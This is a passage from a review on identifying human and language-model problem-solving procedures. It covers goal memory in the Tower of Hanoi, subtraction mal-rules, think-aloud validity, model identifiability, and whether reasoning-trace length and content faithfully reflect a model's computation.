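Recursive subgoaling requires the solver to put a goal aside and return to it later. Older versions of ACT-R and Soar handled this with a goal stack. A new goal goes on top of the stack, and when the solver achieves it, the previous goal is still available underneath.

Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere tested predictions of this kind against the time people took on each move. They guided participants towards recursive subgoaling and varied the arrangement of the disks, which made it hard to memorise a sequence. In perfect solutions to four-disk problems, people took 9.7 seconds on the first move, 6.6 on the ninth and 5.4 on the thirteenth, the moves where the solver has to start planning for a new largest disk. The fifth move took 3.1 seconds, and the others took between 2.0 and 2.9.

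The four slowest moves fall at the same positions as the moves on which Anzai and Simon's learner talked most. In the five-disk data, the seven slowest moves also follow her pattern, except for move 13. Someone using the fixed cycle would have no reason to slow down at these points, so response times can distinguish strategies that produce identical moves. But Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere had steered people towards the strategy they found. They say that suitable instructions more or less guarantee it, and they worry that the results may only reflect the logical structure of the puzzle.

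In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) accept that these participants used recursive subgoaling but reject the idea that they kept their goals on a stack. In a four-disk problem, the solver decides before the first move that disk 3 must go to peg B, and doesn't need this goal again until after the second move, about five to ten seconds later. A stack would keep the goal available, in the right order, without effort. Human memory for other things doesn't work that way. In an earlier paper, *Memory for Goals*, Altmann and Trafton (1999) give the example of people who leave the original in the photocopier after taking their copies. Copying the document was the first goal they set, so a stack should keep it until every step is done, including collecting the original.

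Interruptions test more directly whether people keep their goals on a stack, which would let them resume without delay. *Interrupting Problem Solving* reports that when a brief unrelated task interrupted people partway through a problem, they took longer to pick up their goals again than they did without an interruption. The delay was longer if the other task was demanding or came early in the solution.

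In Altmann and Trafton's ACT-R model, a goal is an ordinary memory that fades and competes with other memories. While planning, the model spends a second or two strengthening each goal, which produces the slow moves. It later retrieves the goal using a cue from the puzzle, usually the disk that the last move uncovered. This model and the stack model each account for 99% of the variance in the four-disk times and 95% in the five-disk times. When Altmann and Trafton switched off goal retrieval in their model, so that it had to plan again from scratch, the five-disk figure dropped to 52%. This suggests that people retrieve goals, but it doesn't show whether they keep them in a stack.

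The errors distinguish the two models better. The stack model never forgets a goal, so it always finishes in the minimum number of moves, which is 15 for four disks and 31 for five. Altmann and Trafton's model sometimes retrieves the wrong goal. Altmann and Trafton fitted it to the response times, fixed its parameters and then ran it 2,000 times to predict how many moves people would need, including on problems where people made errors. The model averaged 17.7 moves on four-disk problems and 50.6 on five-disk problems, while people averaged 19.2 and 53.5.

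John Anderson and Scott Douglass also abandoned the goal stack in 2001, after finding that retrieving a goal slowed people down more than forming or storing one. In their model, each subgoal carries a link to the goal it serves. The model can lose a goal that has faded, but unlike Altmann and Trafton's, it can't retrieve the wrong one.

All three models can conclude that disk 3 has to go to peg B, and a person could truthfully say so under any of them. The models differ on whether people retrieve the goal from the top of a stack, through a link or by seeing a disk. For people who have learned recursive subgoaling, a reference procedure can fairly safely include "retrieve the goal" as a step, but specifying how they retrieve it would mean assuming one of these disputed accounts.

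### What wrong subtractions reveal

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose arithmetic errors followed a rule, though his teacher had thought for much of the school year that they were random. Whenever a column came to 10 or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and left out the units digit. Asked for 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. In the right-hand column, 5 + 8 makes 13, so he wrote 1. In the next column, 7 + 2 makes 9. Then 9 + 8 makes 17, so he wrote 1, and 2 + 1 makes 3.

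Brown and Burton's program BUGGY represented a skill such as subtraction as a network of small procedures, and a mal-rule as a small change to one of them. They first used it as a game to train teachers, who had to work out a simulated pupil's mal-rule from examples. A later program, DEBUGGY, searched for the mal-rule, or combination of mal-rules, that best explained a real pupil's answers to a whole test. This is a demanding standard, because the mal-rule has to predict which answers will be wrong and the exact digits of each wrong answer.

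Brown and VanLehn (1980) report in *Repair Theory* that the two programs had analysed the work of thousands of pupils. The catalogue for subtraction contained 89 mal-rules by then, and a list that Friend and Burton compiled in 1981 had 110. Many pupils had more than one mal-rule at a time, but many others fitted nothing in the catalogue. Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that diagnostic programs of this kind, including those based on Young and O'Shea's rules, failed to diagnose about half the children they analysed.

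Some of the failures must be slips, where a child knows what to do but does something else. Brown and VanLehn's theory suggests another reason. They wanted to know why pupils have the mal-rules they do and not others, and proposed that most arise in two steps. First, a pupil who has forgotten or never learned part of the procedure gets stuck, which Brown and VanLehn call an impasse. Then the pupil improvises a repair to carry on.

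Take a pupil who can borrow but has never learned to borrow from a zero. On 407 − 108, where the correct answer is 299, the pupil tries to take 1 from the 0 and can't. The theory allows several repairs:

| Repair | What the pupil does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| skip the step | leaves the 0 alone but still adds 10 to the 7 | 309 |
| try the next column | takes the 1 from the 4 and still adds 10 to the 7 | 209 |
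| go back and swap the digits | gives up on borrowing and takes 7 from 8 | 301 |
| go back and count | gives up on borrowing, counts down from 7 and runs out at 0 | 300 |

Missing knowledge doesn't always lead to an impasse. A pupil who has learned to change the 0 to a 9, but not to take 1 from the 4 afterwards, never gets stuck and writes 399.

To test the theory, Brown and VanLehn wrote out a correct subtraction procedure as rules, deleted the rules one at a time and applied every repair to every impasse that resulted. They also gave the program a few checks that a pupil might make, such as checking that an answer has no gap in the middle. The program generated 33 procedures, of which one was correct, one was absurd, 21 were in the catalogue and 10 were mal-rules that nobody had yet seen. Only 16 of those 21 had been in the catalogue three months earlier, so some of the theory's predictions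 had already come true.

The 21 are still less than a quarter of the 89 known mal-rules. Brown and VanLehn could have raised the number to 43 by also letting the procedure get stuck under nine conditions chosen to match the data. They decided against it because the theory would then have been too easy to adjust to any set of results. This was the right decision, because a theory that can produce almost any mal-rule does little to explain what a particular pupil is doing.

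### How stable the mal-rules are

A pupil who invents a repair during a test has no reason to invent the same one next time. Brown and VanLehn predicted that a pupil who doesn't remember the repair may show one mal-rule consistently on Monday and a different one consistently on Wednesday, which they call bug migration. The two should be repairs to the same impasse, so a pupil's answer to 407 − 108 might change from 309 to 209, but not from 309 to 399. A pupil might also switch repairs in the middle of a test, which Brown and VanLehn call tinkering. DEBUGGY gives no diagnosis in that case because it looks for a consistent pattern.

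Brown and VanLehn had seen examples of both migration and tinkering, and also pupils who kept the same mal-rule for months. Their evidence for migration was still anecdotal, and they found the few cases of tinkering by going through tests by hand. VanLehn later wrote in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that a 1982 study had confirmed many of the theory's claims.

The answer 309 is good evidence of what the pupil did on that problem, but migration makes it weaker evidence of a lasting procedure in the pupil's head. The pupil may have a lasting gap in knowledge and make up the rest as needed. Brown and VanLehn admit they had assumed that mal-rules were stable because errors in computer programs are, and say their first reaction to signs of migration was "shock and disbelief."

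Brown and VanLehn did not intend rule deletion to describe how pupils come to have gaps. VanLehn then developed a theory of how pupils learn the procedure, and *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) compares it with the work of several thousand pupils. In such a theory, pupils' incomplete procedures depend on which lessons they have had, so a model of how children subtract must also specify the stage of the curriculum.

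Pupils who get every answer right may also use different methods. Schools teach at least two ways of borrowing across a zero. In 407 − 108, a pupil can change the 0 straight to a 9 and borrow from the 4, or first borrow from the 4 to make the 0 a 10, then reduce it to 9 when lending to the units column. Brown and VanLehn say the second is more common in schools. Both give 299, so only the crossings-out on the page would show which one the pupil used. The order of steps also varies. Altmann and Trafton cite a 1989 study in which people doing arithmetic varied greatly in how they chose their next goal, and even the same person was not always consistent.

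### What people can and can't report

Think-aloud protocols add evidence about the steps between moves or written digits. Without a protocol, nobody could have told that Anzai and Simon's learner changed strategy. Psychologists have long disputed whether we should believe what people say about their own thinking.

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it rather than by looking inward, which is why outside observers often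 give the same explanations.

K. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that this evidence concerns the wrong kind of report. They held that people working on a task can say aloud whatever is already in their short-term memory, such as "2 has to go to B", and that this may slow them down but doesn't change the steps they take. Asking people to explain or justify themselves is different, because it makes them do extra thinking. Asking afterwards is riskier still, since they may have forgotten what they attended to or never attended to the thing in question. The shoppers had no reason to think about position, so they had no thoughts about it to report.

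The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly show that people are bad at saying why they did something, while Ericsson and Simon defend reports of what people were thinking about at the time. Anzai and Simon's learner fits this division well. She named disks, pegs and goals throughout, but VanLehn found that she hardly ever stated a rule in a recognisable form, and never in general terms, so he had to infer the rules from what she said and did. Even a truthful think-aloud protocol is therefore an incomplete record of the procedure.

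Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its account of column addition after its answer, and the account is what an outside observer would have guessed, so it resembles the shoppers' explanations. A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud, at least in its timing. But Ericsson and Simon's defence of thinking aloud rests on a theory of human short-term memory, in which the words come from the same store the person uses to solve the problem. Applying that defence to language models would require separate evidence that something similar is true of them.

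Allen Newell and Simon had turned protocols into a method for identifying an individual's strategy. The researcher divides the protocol into steps, draws the solver's path through the problem and writes production rules that reproduce that path. For one person solving a puzzle in which letters stand for digits, the path had 267 points. Newell and Simon's rules generated 237 of these points and 23 others, and they scored the fit as 80%.

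The method never became a standard tool. Ohlsson's review of the history of problem-solving research gives two main reasons. First, the method had no systematic way to combine results from different people, so each study ended with a detailed model of one person. Second, Newell and Simon had hoped to use it to find general strategies, but the search failed. Researchers who wanted general principles began to look for them in the cognitive architecture instead. Automated coding might now make protocols less work to analyse, but it wouldn't by itself provide a way to combine results from different people.

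### One procedure, several or a changing mix

Untrained people solving the Tower of Hanoi are best described as using a changing mix of strategies. They can switch strategies within a single solution, and some never discover recursive subgoaling. The closest thing to a single human procedure comes from experiments in which researchers guided people towards a strategy and made the alternatives hard to use. A reference procedure based on those experiments therefore describes what people do after that guidance.

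The case for a standard procedure is stronger for subtraction than for the Tower of Hanoi, because schools teach one. A researcher can find out which version a class was taught and use pupils' written borrowing marks to check whether they followed it. Pupils who make mistakes vary much more. Some apply the same mal-rule for months, others change it between tests or within one, and the diagnostic programs can't classify about half of them.

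In both tasks, a benchmark would need a set of acceptable procedures and an account of when people use each. A language model's trace that departs from one procedure may match another. The fixed cycle and recursive subgoaling produce the same moves in the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, so the moves alone can't distinguish them. Subtraction errors are more useful for identifying the procedure than correct Tower of Hanoi solutions, because the wrong answers 309 and 209 point to different steps. But a wrong answer narrows down the procedure only for that problem, since a pupil may write 309 one day and 209 another.

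## Why a good fit does not identify the procedure

Two different process models might predict pupils' wrong answers, hesitations and order of steps equally closely. A close fit therefore doesn't establish identifiability, which means that the available data could single out one model or one set of parameter values.

### Parameters that compensate for one another

In ACT-R's memory equations, you can add the same number c to every activation A and to the threshold τ, and multiply the latency factor F by e^c, without changing retrieval times or the probability of retrieval. The times stay the same because F · e^c · e^(−(A + c)) equals F · e^(−A), and the probability stays the same because it depends only on the difference A − τ. Failures also take as long as before. As Nicenboim and Vasishth explain in *Models of retrieval in sentence comprehension* (2016), standard ACT-R ends a failed retrieval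 after a time proportional to e^(−τ), so multiplying F by e^c cancels the effect of adding c to τ.

The fact in the earlier worked example has an activation of −0.88, a threshold of −1, noise of 0.4 and F = 1 second, so the model predicts that retrieval takes 2.4 seconds and succeeds 58% of the time. Adding c = 1 to the activation and threshold, and multiplying F by e^c, gives an activation of 0.12, a threshold of 0 and F = 2.72 seconds. The model's predictions stay the same, so nobody could tell from retrieval times and failures which set of values is right. The relation F = 0.35e^τ, which Anderson and colleagues reported, doesn't help, because the shift multiplies both sides by e^c.

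Modellers usually deal with this by fixing one of the values. In the experiment with the hippie in the park, Anderson and colleagues took the association parameter S from earlier work and estimated F at 890 milliseconds. If they had set S half a unit higher, the activation of every sentence would have risen by the same amount, and they would have estimated F at about 1,470 milliseconds with the same predicted times. The value of F can therefore be interpreted only relative to the chosen value of S.

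It is easy to fix the wrong parameter. *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model* reports a simulation in which 25 artificial participants retrieved either a correct or an incorrect memory, and the researchers tried to recover the parameters from the times and choices. They fixed the spread of the correct memory's activation at 1. By the paper's own equations, this does not remove the trade-off between F and the average activations, because multiplying F by e^c and adding c to both averages leaves the times and choices unchanged, whatever the spread. As one would expect, the method recovered F and the two average activations less accurately than the other parameters, which it recovered very accurately. Accuracy stopped improving at about 250 trials per participant, and even with 50,000 trials the estimates of the two activations tended to rise and fall together. The difference between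 the two activations doesn't depend on c, so it is safer to interpret than either value alone.

A proof can sometimes show in advance what the data can determine. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) presents a statistical model of language models' accuracy and chain-of-thought length. The paper proves which combinations of parameters two versions of the model must share to predict the same data. Some parameters affect the predictions only through their products, so reversing the signs of one whole set and of one other parameter changes no prediction.

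Trade-offs undermine a reference procedure most when a parameter can make up for a missing step. Suppose a model that retrieves one fact per column predicts the right times with F = 1 second. A model that retrieves two equally active facts per column predicts the same average retrieval time per column with F = 0.5 seconds. The second model can fail at either retrieval, so errors could distinguish the two models unless the modeller also lowers the threshold to compensate.

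### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether a mental image is stored as something like a picture or as propositions, which are abstract statements about parts and their relations. John Anderson, the main developer of ACT-R, argued that behaviour alone could not show which view was right. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he proved that a model with one kind of representation can mimic a model with another.

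The proof constructs the rival model by translating the picture model's pictures into descriptions. Suppose the picture model turns what a person sees into a picture I, changes pictures by an operation T and turns the final picture into a response by an operation D. Suppose also that a function f translates each picture into a unique description, and that f⁻¹ translates descriptions back. The rival model stores f(I) instead of I. To change a description, it applies f⁻¹, then T, then f, and to respond, it applies f⁻¹ and then D. It therefore gives the same response as the picture model to every stimulus. It also goes through matching internal states in the same order, so it predicts the same response times if each step takes as long as the corresponding step in the picture model. Anderson acknowledges that this last condition may require the rival to translate very fast, but says that in practice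 there is usually a simpler rival that needs no translation.

In one of Anderson's examples, people see a tilted letter, such as an R, and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. A picture model stores the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, turns the grid by a small angle at each step until it is upright, and compares it with a stored R. A propositional model stores a list of lines and angles and changes the orientation angle by the same small amount at each step. Both models take longer the further the letter is tilted.

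In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions and objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. The assumption matters because no such function exists if one representation discards a detail that the other keeps. People's errors might then show whether they have lost the detail.

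Even if Anderson is right, a sensible response to the theorem is for a reference procedure to specify the steps and leave the storage format open. The mimicking model goes through the same number of corresponding steps in the same order, so "take 1 from the 5" can be a correct step whether the person stores the 5 as a picture or as a proposition. Anderson agrees that the two systems need not differ at a useful level of abstraction.

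The order of steps can also be hard to identify. The psychologist James Townsend showed that serial models, which do one thing at a time, and parallel models, which do several at once, can predict identical response times. Suppose someone has to check two digits. In the serial model, each check takes 100 milliseconds on average. In the parallel model, both checks start together with half the capacity each, so each would take 200 milliseconds on average at that rate. If the times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a check finishing in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has been running, the first of the two finishes after 100 milliseconds on average. The other then gets all the capacity and takes another 100 on average. The whole distribution of total times is the same in both models, so timing more trials of the same kind won't distinguish them.

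A different experiment might show whether people check two digits one after the other or both at once. In 1995 Townsend and Nozawa described a method that makes each part of a task harder separately, then both together. Suppose blurring the first digit raises the time to check it from 400 to 600 milliseconds, and blurring the second raises its time from 300 to 500. If people check one digit after the other, blurring the second adds 200 milliseconds whether or not the first is blurred. If they check both at once, and neither check slows the other, they finish when the slower check does. Blurring the second digit then adds 100 milliseconds if the first is clear and nothing if the first is blurred. The method relies on each blur affecting only one check.

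In *Deriving critical tests of ACT-R using systems factorial technology*, Fisher, Houpt and colleagues (2024) worked out what ACT-R predicts for experiments of this kind. Modellers can choose ACT-R's parameter values, rules and stored facts quite freely, but its core assumptions are incompatible with most parallel models of perception. Evidence for one of those models would therefore count against ACT-R itself, not just one modeller's choices.

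This is close to what Roberts and Pashler recommend in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). They argue that a close fit does not show three things a reader needs to know: which results the theory could not have fitted, how precisely the data rule out those results, and which other results were plausible. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, they accept Kepler's work as good practice because it was easy to see how observations might have contradicted it. Similarly, it is impressive to predict correctly that a pupil will answer 309 to 407 − 108 if the model ruled out 209, 301 and 399, but much less so if the modeller could choose any of the 89 known mal-rules after seeing the answer.

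Writing the model in an established architecture narrows the choice of procedures, but not enough to identify one. In *Thirty-Nine ACT-R Models of Decision Making*, Mehlhorn compares 39 models of how people decide based on what they can remember, all written in ACT-R. Statistical comparison can rank only the models that the researcher includes. For the guessing game described earlier, Stocco and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.996 for the model with competing rules over the memory model. This probability holds only if the two models were equally likely beforehand and there was no third possibility.

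A model can even fit well by doing something no person could do. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model write candidate models of human choices. To ensure that a model used only outcomes the person had already seen, they changed the later data and rejected the model if its earlier predictions changed. Without checks of this kind, the search tended to produce models that broke such constraints.

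### Problems that cannot separate two methods

Two procedures may differ clearly and still give the same answers to the problems on a test. Consider a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, and another who borrows but forgets to reduce the next column:

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller from larger | Borrow without reducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 52 − 18 | 34 | 46 | 44 |

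On 52 − 17, the first pupil works out 7 − 2 = 5 and the second works out 12 − 7 = 5. Both then take 1 from 5 in the tens column and answer 45. On 52 − 18, the first writes 6 in the units column and the second writes 4.

If the bottom units digit is larger than the top one by k, the first pupil writes k and the second writes 10 − k, so the two mal-rules give the same answer only when k = 5. Of the 45 pairs of units digits that require borrowing, 5 have this difference, or about one problem in nine. A researcher can leave those problems out but still needs several of the others, because a single answer of 44 might be a slip by someone who normally does reduce the next column.

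Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, give a similar example from algebra. A pupil who answers −4 to (−2)² may have read it as −(2²) or may have multiplied −2 by 2. A follow-up problem, (−3)², can tell these mistakes apart, since the first should lead to −9 and the second to −6. But (−2)³ would be a poor choice, because the first mistake gives −8, which is also the correct answer. Xu and Yu also prove that if a language model sees only the problem and the pupil's answer, writing a longer chain of thought can't add any information about which mistake the pupil made. They don't report any results from pupils.

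Expected information gain, a general measure for choosing problems, is the average amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. If the two subtraction mal-rules are equally likely and pupils apply them without slips, 52 − 17 provides no information, while 52 − 18 provides one bit, enough to decide between the rules.

For some pairs of methods, no problem provides any information as long as researchers record only the answers. Schools have taught two correct ways of handling a column in which the top digit is too small:

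| Step in 52 − 18 | Decomposition | Equal additions |
|---|---|---|
| Units | change the 2 to 12, then 12 − 8 = 4 | change the 2 to 12, then 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Adjustment | reduce the 5 on top to 4 | raise the 1 below to 2 |
| Tens | 4 − 1 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Taking 1 from the top digit has the same effect on the difference as adding 1 to the bottom digit, so the two methods give the same answer to every subtraction. A pupil who forgets the adjustment gets 44 with either method, so that error doesn't distinguish them either. As with the equivalent strategies for the Tower of Hanoi, a researcher needs evidence from the intermediate steps to tell which method a pupil used, such as whether the pupil crossed out the 5 or wrote a small 1 beside the bottom digit.

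### Could the right model have won?

Model recovery tests whether an experiment and a method of analysis can distinguish the candidate models. The researcher simulates data from one candidate, fits every candidate to those data and checks whether the one that generated them fits best. If it often doesn't, a worse fit to real data is weak evidence against that model.

Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, did this for a task in which a first choice leads, with some randomness, to one of two further choices, which may bring a reward. They compared four versions of a theory of how people learn which choices lead to rewards with a model from a rival theory. The rival model won whenever it had generated the data, but the fullest version of the main theory often lost to simpler versions that lacked one of its learning rules.

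For the 23 real participants, AIC favoured the fullest version, while BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured two of the simpler ones. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues chose the fullest version, partly because the analysis tended to misidentify it as one of the others. That choice is reasonable, but the data don't establish which learning rules the participants used.

They also used simulations to check how well they could recover parameter values. From choices alone, the correlation between true and recovered values was above 0.6 for only one parameter of the fullest version. After they added response times, it was above 0.9 for three of the parameters that the fullest version shared with the new model. But adding response times barely improved their ability to tell which version had generated the data. A researcher can therefore estimate a model's parameters precisely and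 still not know whether it is the right model.

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) combined model recovery with well-chosen test items. Its system, Auto-Psych, uses language models to write theories of how people perform a task, then selects the items with the highest expected information gain for distinguishing those theories. One of the three tasks was judging which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. To test the system, the researchers withheld one published model, generated answers from it and ran the search. In all three tasks, Auto-Psych's theories matched the withheld model's predictions across all possible items more closely than the best of the other published models did.

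These results are good for prediction, but the test didn't isolate how much choosing the items well contributed. It also measured recovery by how close the predictions were. Programs for decomposition and equal additions give the same answers, so a method that compared only answers would count either program as a perfect recovery of the other. To test whether a procedure has been recovered, the measure has to include the intermediate steps.

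### Adding what people say

Think-aloud protocols provide some evidence about intermediate steps. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested whether using these protocols changes the model a researcher ends up with. Seventy-two people each made 19 choices between two risky options while thinking aloud. A language model then wrote candidate programs to model each person's choices, once from the choices alone and once from the choices and the person's words.

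Programs in the three main classes either combined the possible gains, losses and probabilities into one value for each option, calculated values and explicitly subtracted one from the other, or applied if-then rules. For 69.4% of participants, the best program changed class when the language model also had the think-aloud data. More than half of the programs that explicitly compared values were replaced by programs that combined information within each option. Fit improved on average, but the new program fit better for only 59.7% of participants.

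The 69.4% is hard to interpret. The search is partly random, so some people's best program might change class if the researchers repeated the search on the choices alone, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often that happens. The first two classes may also make some of the same predictions. In the usual formula for turning values into choices, the probability of choosing an option depends only on the difference between the two values, whether or not the program calculates that difference as a separate step. Xie and colleagues say the changes are real differences in how the programs work, but nobody knows which procedure any participant actually used. The study shows that verbal reports can change which model a search selects, but it doesn't show that the new model is more often correct.

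A test of whether a language model's trace is faithful may miss omissions that the trace shares with people's reports of their own thinking, if researchers used those reports to choose the reference procedure. The test relies on one kind of self-report to check another, though it isn't strictly circular, because the reports come from people and the trace comes from a language model. If people don't mention that they recognised an answer from memory, the reference procedure may leave recognition out. A language model trained on human writing may leave it out too, and its trace would then pass the test because of the shared omission.

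Xie and colleagues partly avoid this by using the reports to suggest programs and then scoring those programs against people's choices. The scoring used ten choices that the language model had not seen when it wrote the programs. These aren't a fully independent test, because the scores also guided the search and determined the final selection, but a program could not be selected just for agreeing with what the person said. This protection fails if two procedures predict the same choices, as decomposition and equal additions do. Only the reports would then distinguish them, so researchers would need other evidence, such as written marks or eye movements.

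A benchmark would be circular if it compared each trace with the most similar procedure from a list of acceptable ones, because the trace would then determine the standard used to judge it. The researcher has to choose the procedure using other evidence about the language model, such as its errors on problems where it wrote no trace.

### From people to language models

Even if psychologists had solved all these problems and knew that a group of pupils subtract by decomposition, a language model that writes the same steps could still compute its answers some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when adding. In a sense this is mimicry again, but the possible procedures can differ more, because rival models of people at least share some assumptions about human memory and speed. For example, ACT-R's limit of one rule at a time narrows down the procedures a person could be using. A language model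 does many calculations in parallel for each piece of text it writes, so nothing obvious prevents it from working out the tens digit before it has written the units digit.

Much of the evidence that psychologists use is also missing for language models. A language model has no eye movements, and the time it takes to produce a word depends largely on the hardware and the amount of text. *Latency-Response Theory Model* uses the length of the chain of thought in place of human response time. But length is a property of the trace, so it can't be independent evidence that the trace is faithful. Errors would be more useful, but a capable language model makes very few on two-digit subtraction.

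Language models learn from human worked solutions, which is a good reason to include human procedures among the candidates but does not show that the models learn those procedures. Training rewards a model for producing the next piece of text, by whatever means. Worked solutions also leave out some of the author's thinking. A textbook shows the finished steps of 52 − 18, but not that the author remembered that 12 − 8 is 4. Solutions also differ in method, and a model that has read about both decomposition and equal additions might use either or neither.

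The reply is stronger when the trace writes out small steps that later steps depend on. If a model writes "change the 5 to 4" and then uses that 4 to work out 4 − 1, it has carried out part of decomposition in the trace. But it could ignore the written 4, work from the original digits and get the same 3. To find out which it did, a researcher could change the written 4 to a 6 and see whether the model writes 5 in the tens column.

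Even when researchers tell or train a language model to follow a given method, a trace that follows it shows only that the model can write in the required form. When psychologists guide people towards recursive subgoaling, they still check whether people use it by looking for pauses where the strategy predicts them.

Asking a model to use a wrong method would make a more demanding test. If a researcher tells a model always to take the smaller digit from the larger and asks only for the answer to 52 − 18, an answer of 46 is hard to explain unless the model has applied the rule in some form. An answer of 34 would show that it hasn't. The test needs a problem on which different methods give different answers. On 52 − 17, for example, the model could get 45 either by following the rule or by borrowing and forgetting to reduce the tens digit.

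If the researcher tells the language model which method to use, the reference procedure does not depend on how people think. An ACT-R or Soar model could still help to write the method out in detail, but its fit to human response times would add nothing to the test. The human data matter only if the researcher lets the language model choose its own method, and even then they provide only a hypothesis about which method it used. Anderson thought that decisive physiological data could settle questions that behavioural data leave open. For a language model, the counterpart would be measurements of its internal activations, which researchers can record and alter far more completely than brain activity.

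## Comparing language models with people and with cognitive models

Most researchers who compare language models with people have used a model's outputs, such as the length of its trace, its choices or the kinds of remarks in its text. These comparisons can show that a model resembles people in some respect, but they cannot show on their own that its trace is faithful.

### Trace length and response time

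In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in a model's chain of thought predicts how long people take to solve the same problem. The published version covers seven tasks, ranging from arithmetic to the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

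*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives its main results for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Within a task, the average correlation between trace length and human response time was 0.57, so length accounted for roughly a third of the variation in response time between problems of the same kind. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took both people and the model the least effort, and the grid puzzles took the most. The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on seven task averages and could be high simply because some kinds of problem need many more steps than others.

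Neither correlation depends on the content of the traces, so shuffling the tokens within every trace wouldn't change either one. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, de Varda says that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and infers that the real computation probably doesn't take place in language.

### The objections and the replies

The paper drew three published objections, and de Varda and colleagues answered each of them. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

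Vankov and colleagues doubted that longer traces reflect more work. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has a reasoning-effort setting that is supposed to control how much it writes before answering. They changed this setting and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for sums as easy as 2 + 2. In their view, it may simply have learned how much text usually goes with each kind of problem. De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and increases with the features that make sums hard for people, such as a carry.

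Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, as a bird and a car both take longer to cover 20 kilometres than 10 but move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues accept this, but say that their claim concerns the rational level, meaning that people and models both put in more effort where a problem demands it. They say that this regularity deserves an explanation even if the mechanisms differ.

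Hu objected that traces may not be faithful. A trace's text may help the model produce its next words without describing the model's computation, in which case counting its tokens doesn't measure thinking. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can track the effort of human thinking even if the trace isn't faithful, and that people's spoken reports aren't a transparent record of their thinking either.

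This reply is a good defence of the original finding, but it also implies that the match between tokens and seconds would hold even if the traces were unfaithful. The match therefore isn't evidence that traces are faithful.

### Effort settings, carries and distillation

Hu then worked with Wang to test whether the match depends on the reasoning-effort setting. They gave six of the tasks to GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B, at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, depending on the task and the model, but their average was nearly identical at all three settings. Hu and Wang conclude that training determines how a model distributes its effort across problems.

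Their evidence for this is weak, because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang state in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the manipulation failed. Their tests of whether effort made a difference were also inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43 (a value below a third would have been moderate evidence of no difference). The experiment therefore can't show whether the match would hold if a model wrote much more or much less.

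Their comparison of easy and hard sums is more informative. They contrasted addition with subtraction, sums without a carry with sums that had one, two numbers with three, and one-digit with two-digit numbers, each in digits and in words. The models wrote longer traces for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. These were the same 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings that barely differed, so they are closer to 16 pieces of evidence than 48. The result still counts against the idea that the models write a standard amount of text for every sum.

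People took reliably longer on sums with a carry when the sums were in digits (p = 0.007), but not when they were in words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more for carries in digits, but the smaller model did not. Hu and Wang treat this shared pattern as a sign of a deeper similarity. However, the effect may be the same size in both formats even if it is significant in only one. Writing out the carry also lengthens a trace, whether or not the model handles the carry that way internally.

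Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues on distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's traces. The larger models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The length of their traces had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with 0.34 for the smaller models, whose traces had the same extended form. A model can therefore learn to write in the style of step-by-step reasoning without its trace lengths matching human difficulty as closely.

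### Tasks where difficulty is harder to see

A model might write more about a syllogism only because its training text treats that form as difficult. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule this out with problems whose form gives no such clue. Each problem gives the beginning and end of a short story, and the solver chooses which of two events more plausibly happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" had to make something seem like part of the act. The better answer is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the other option is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

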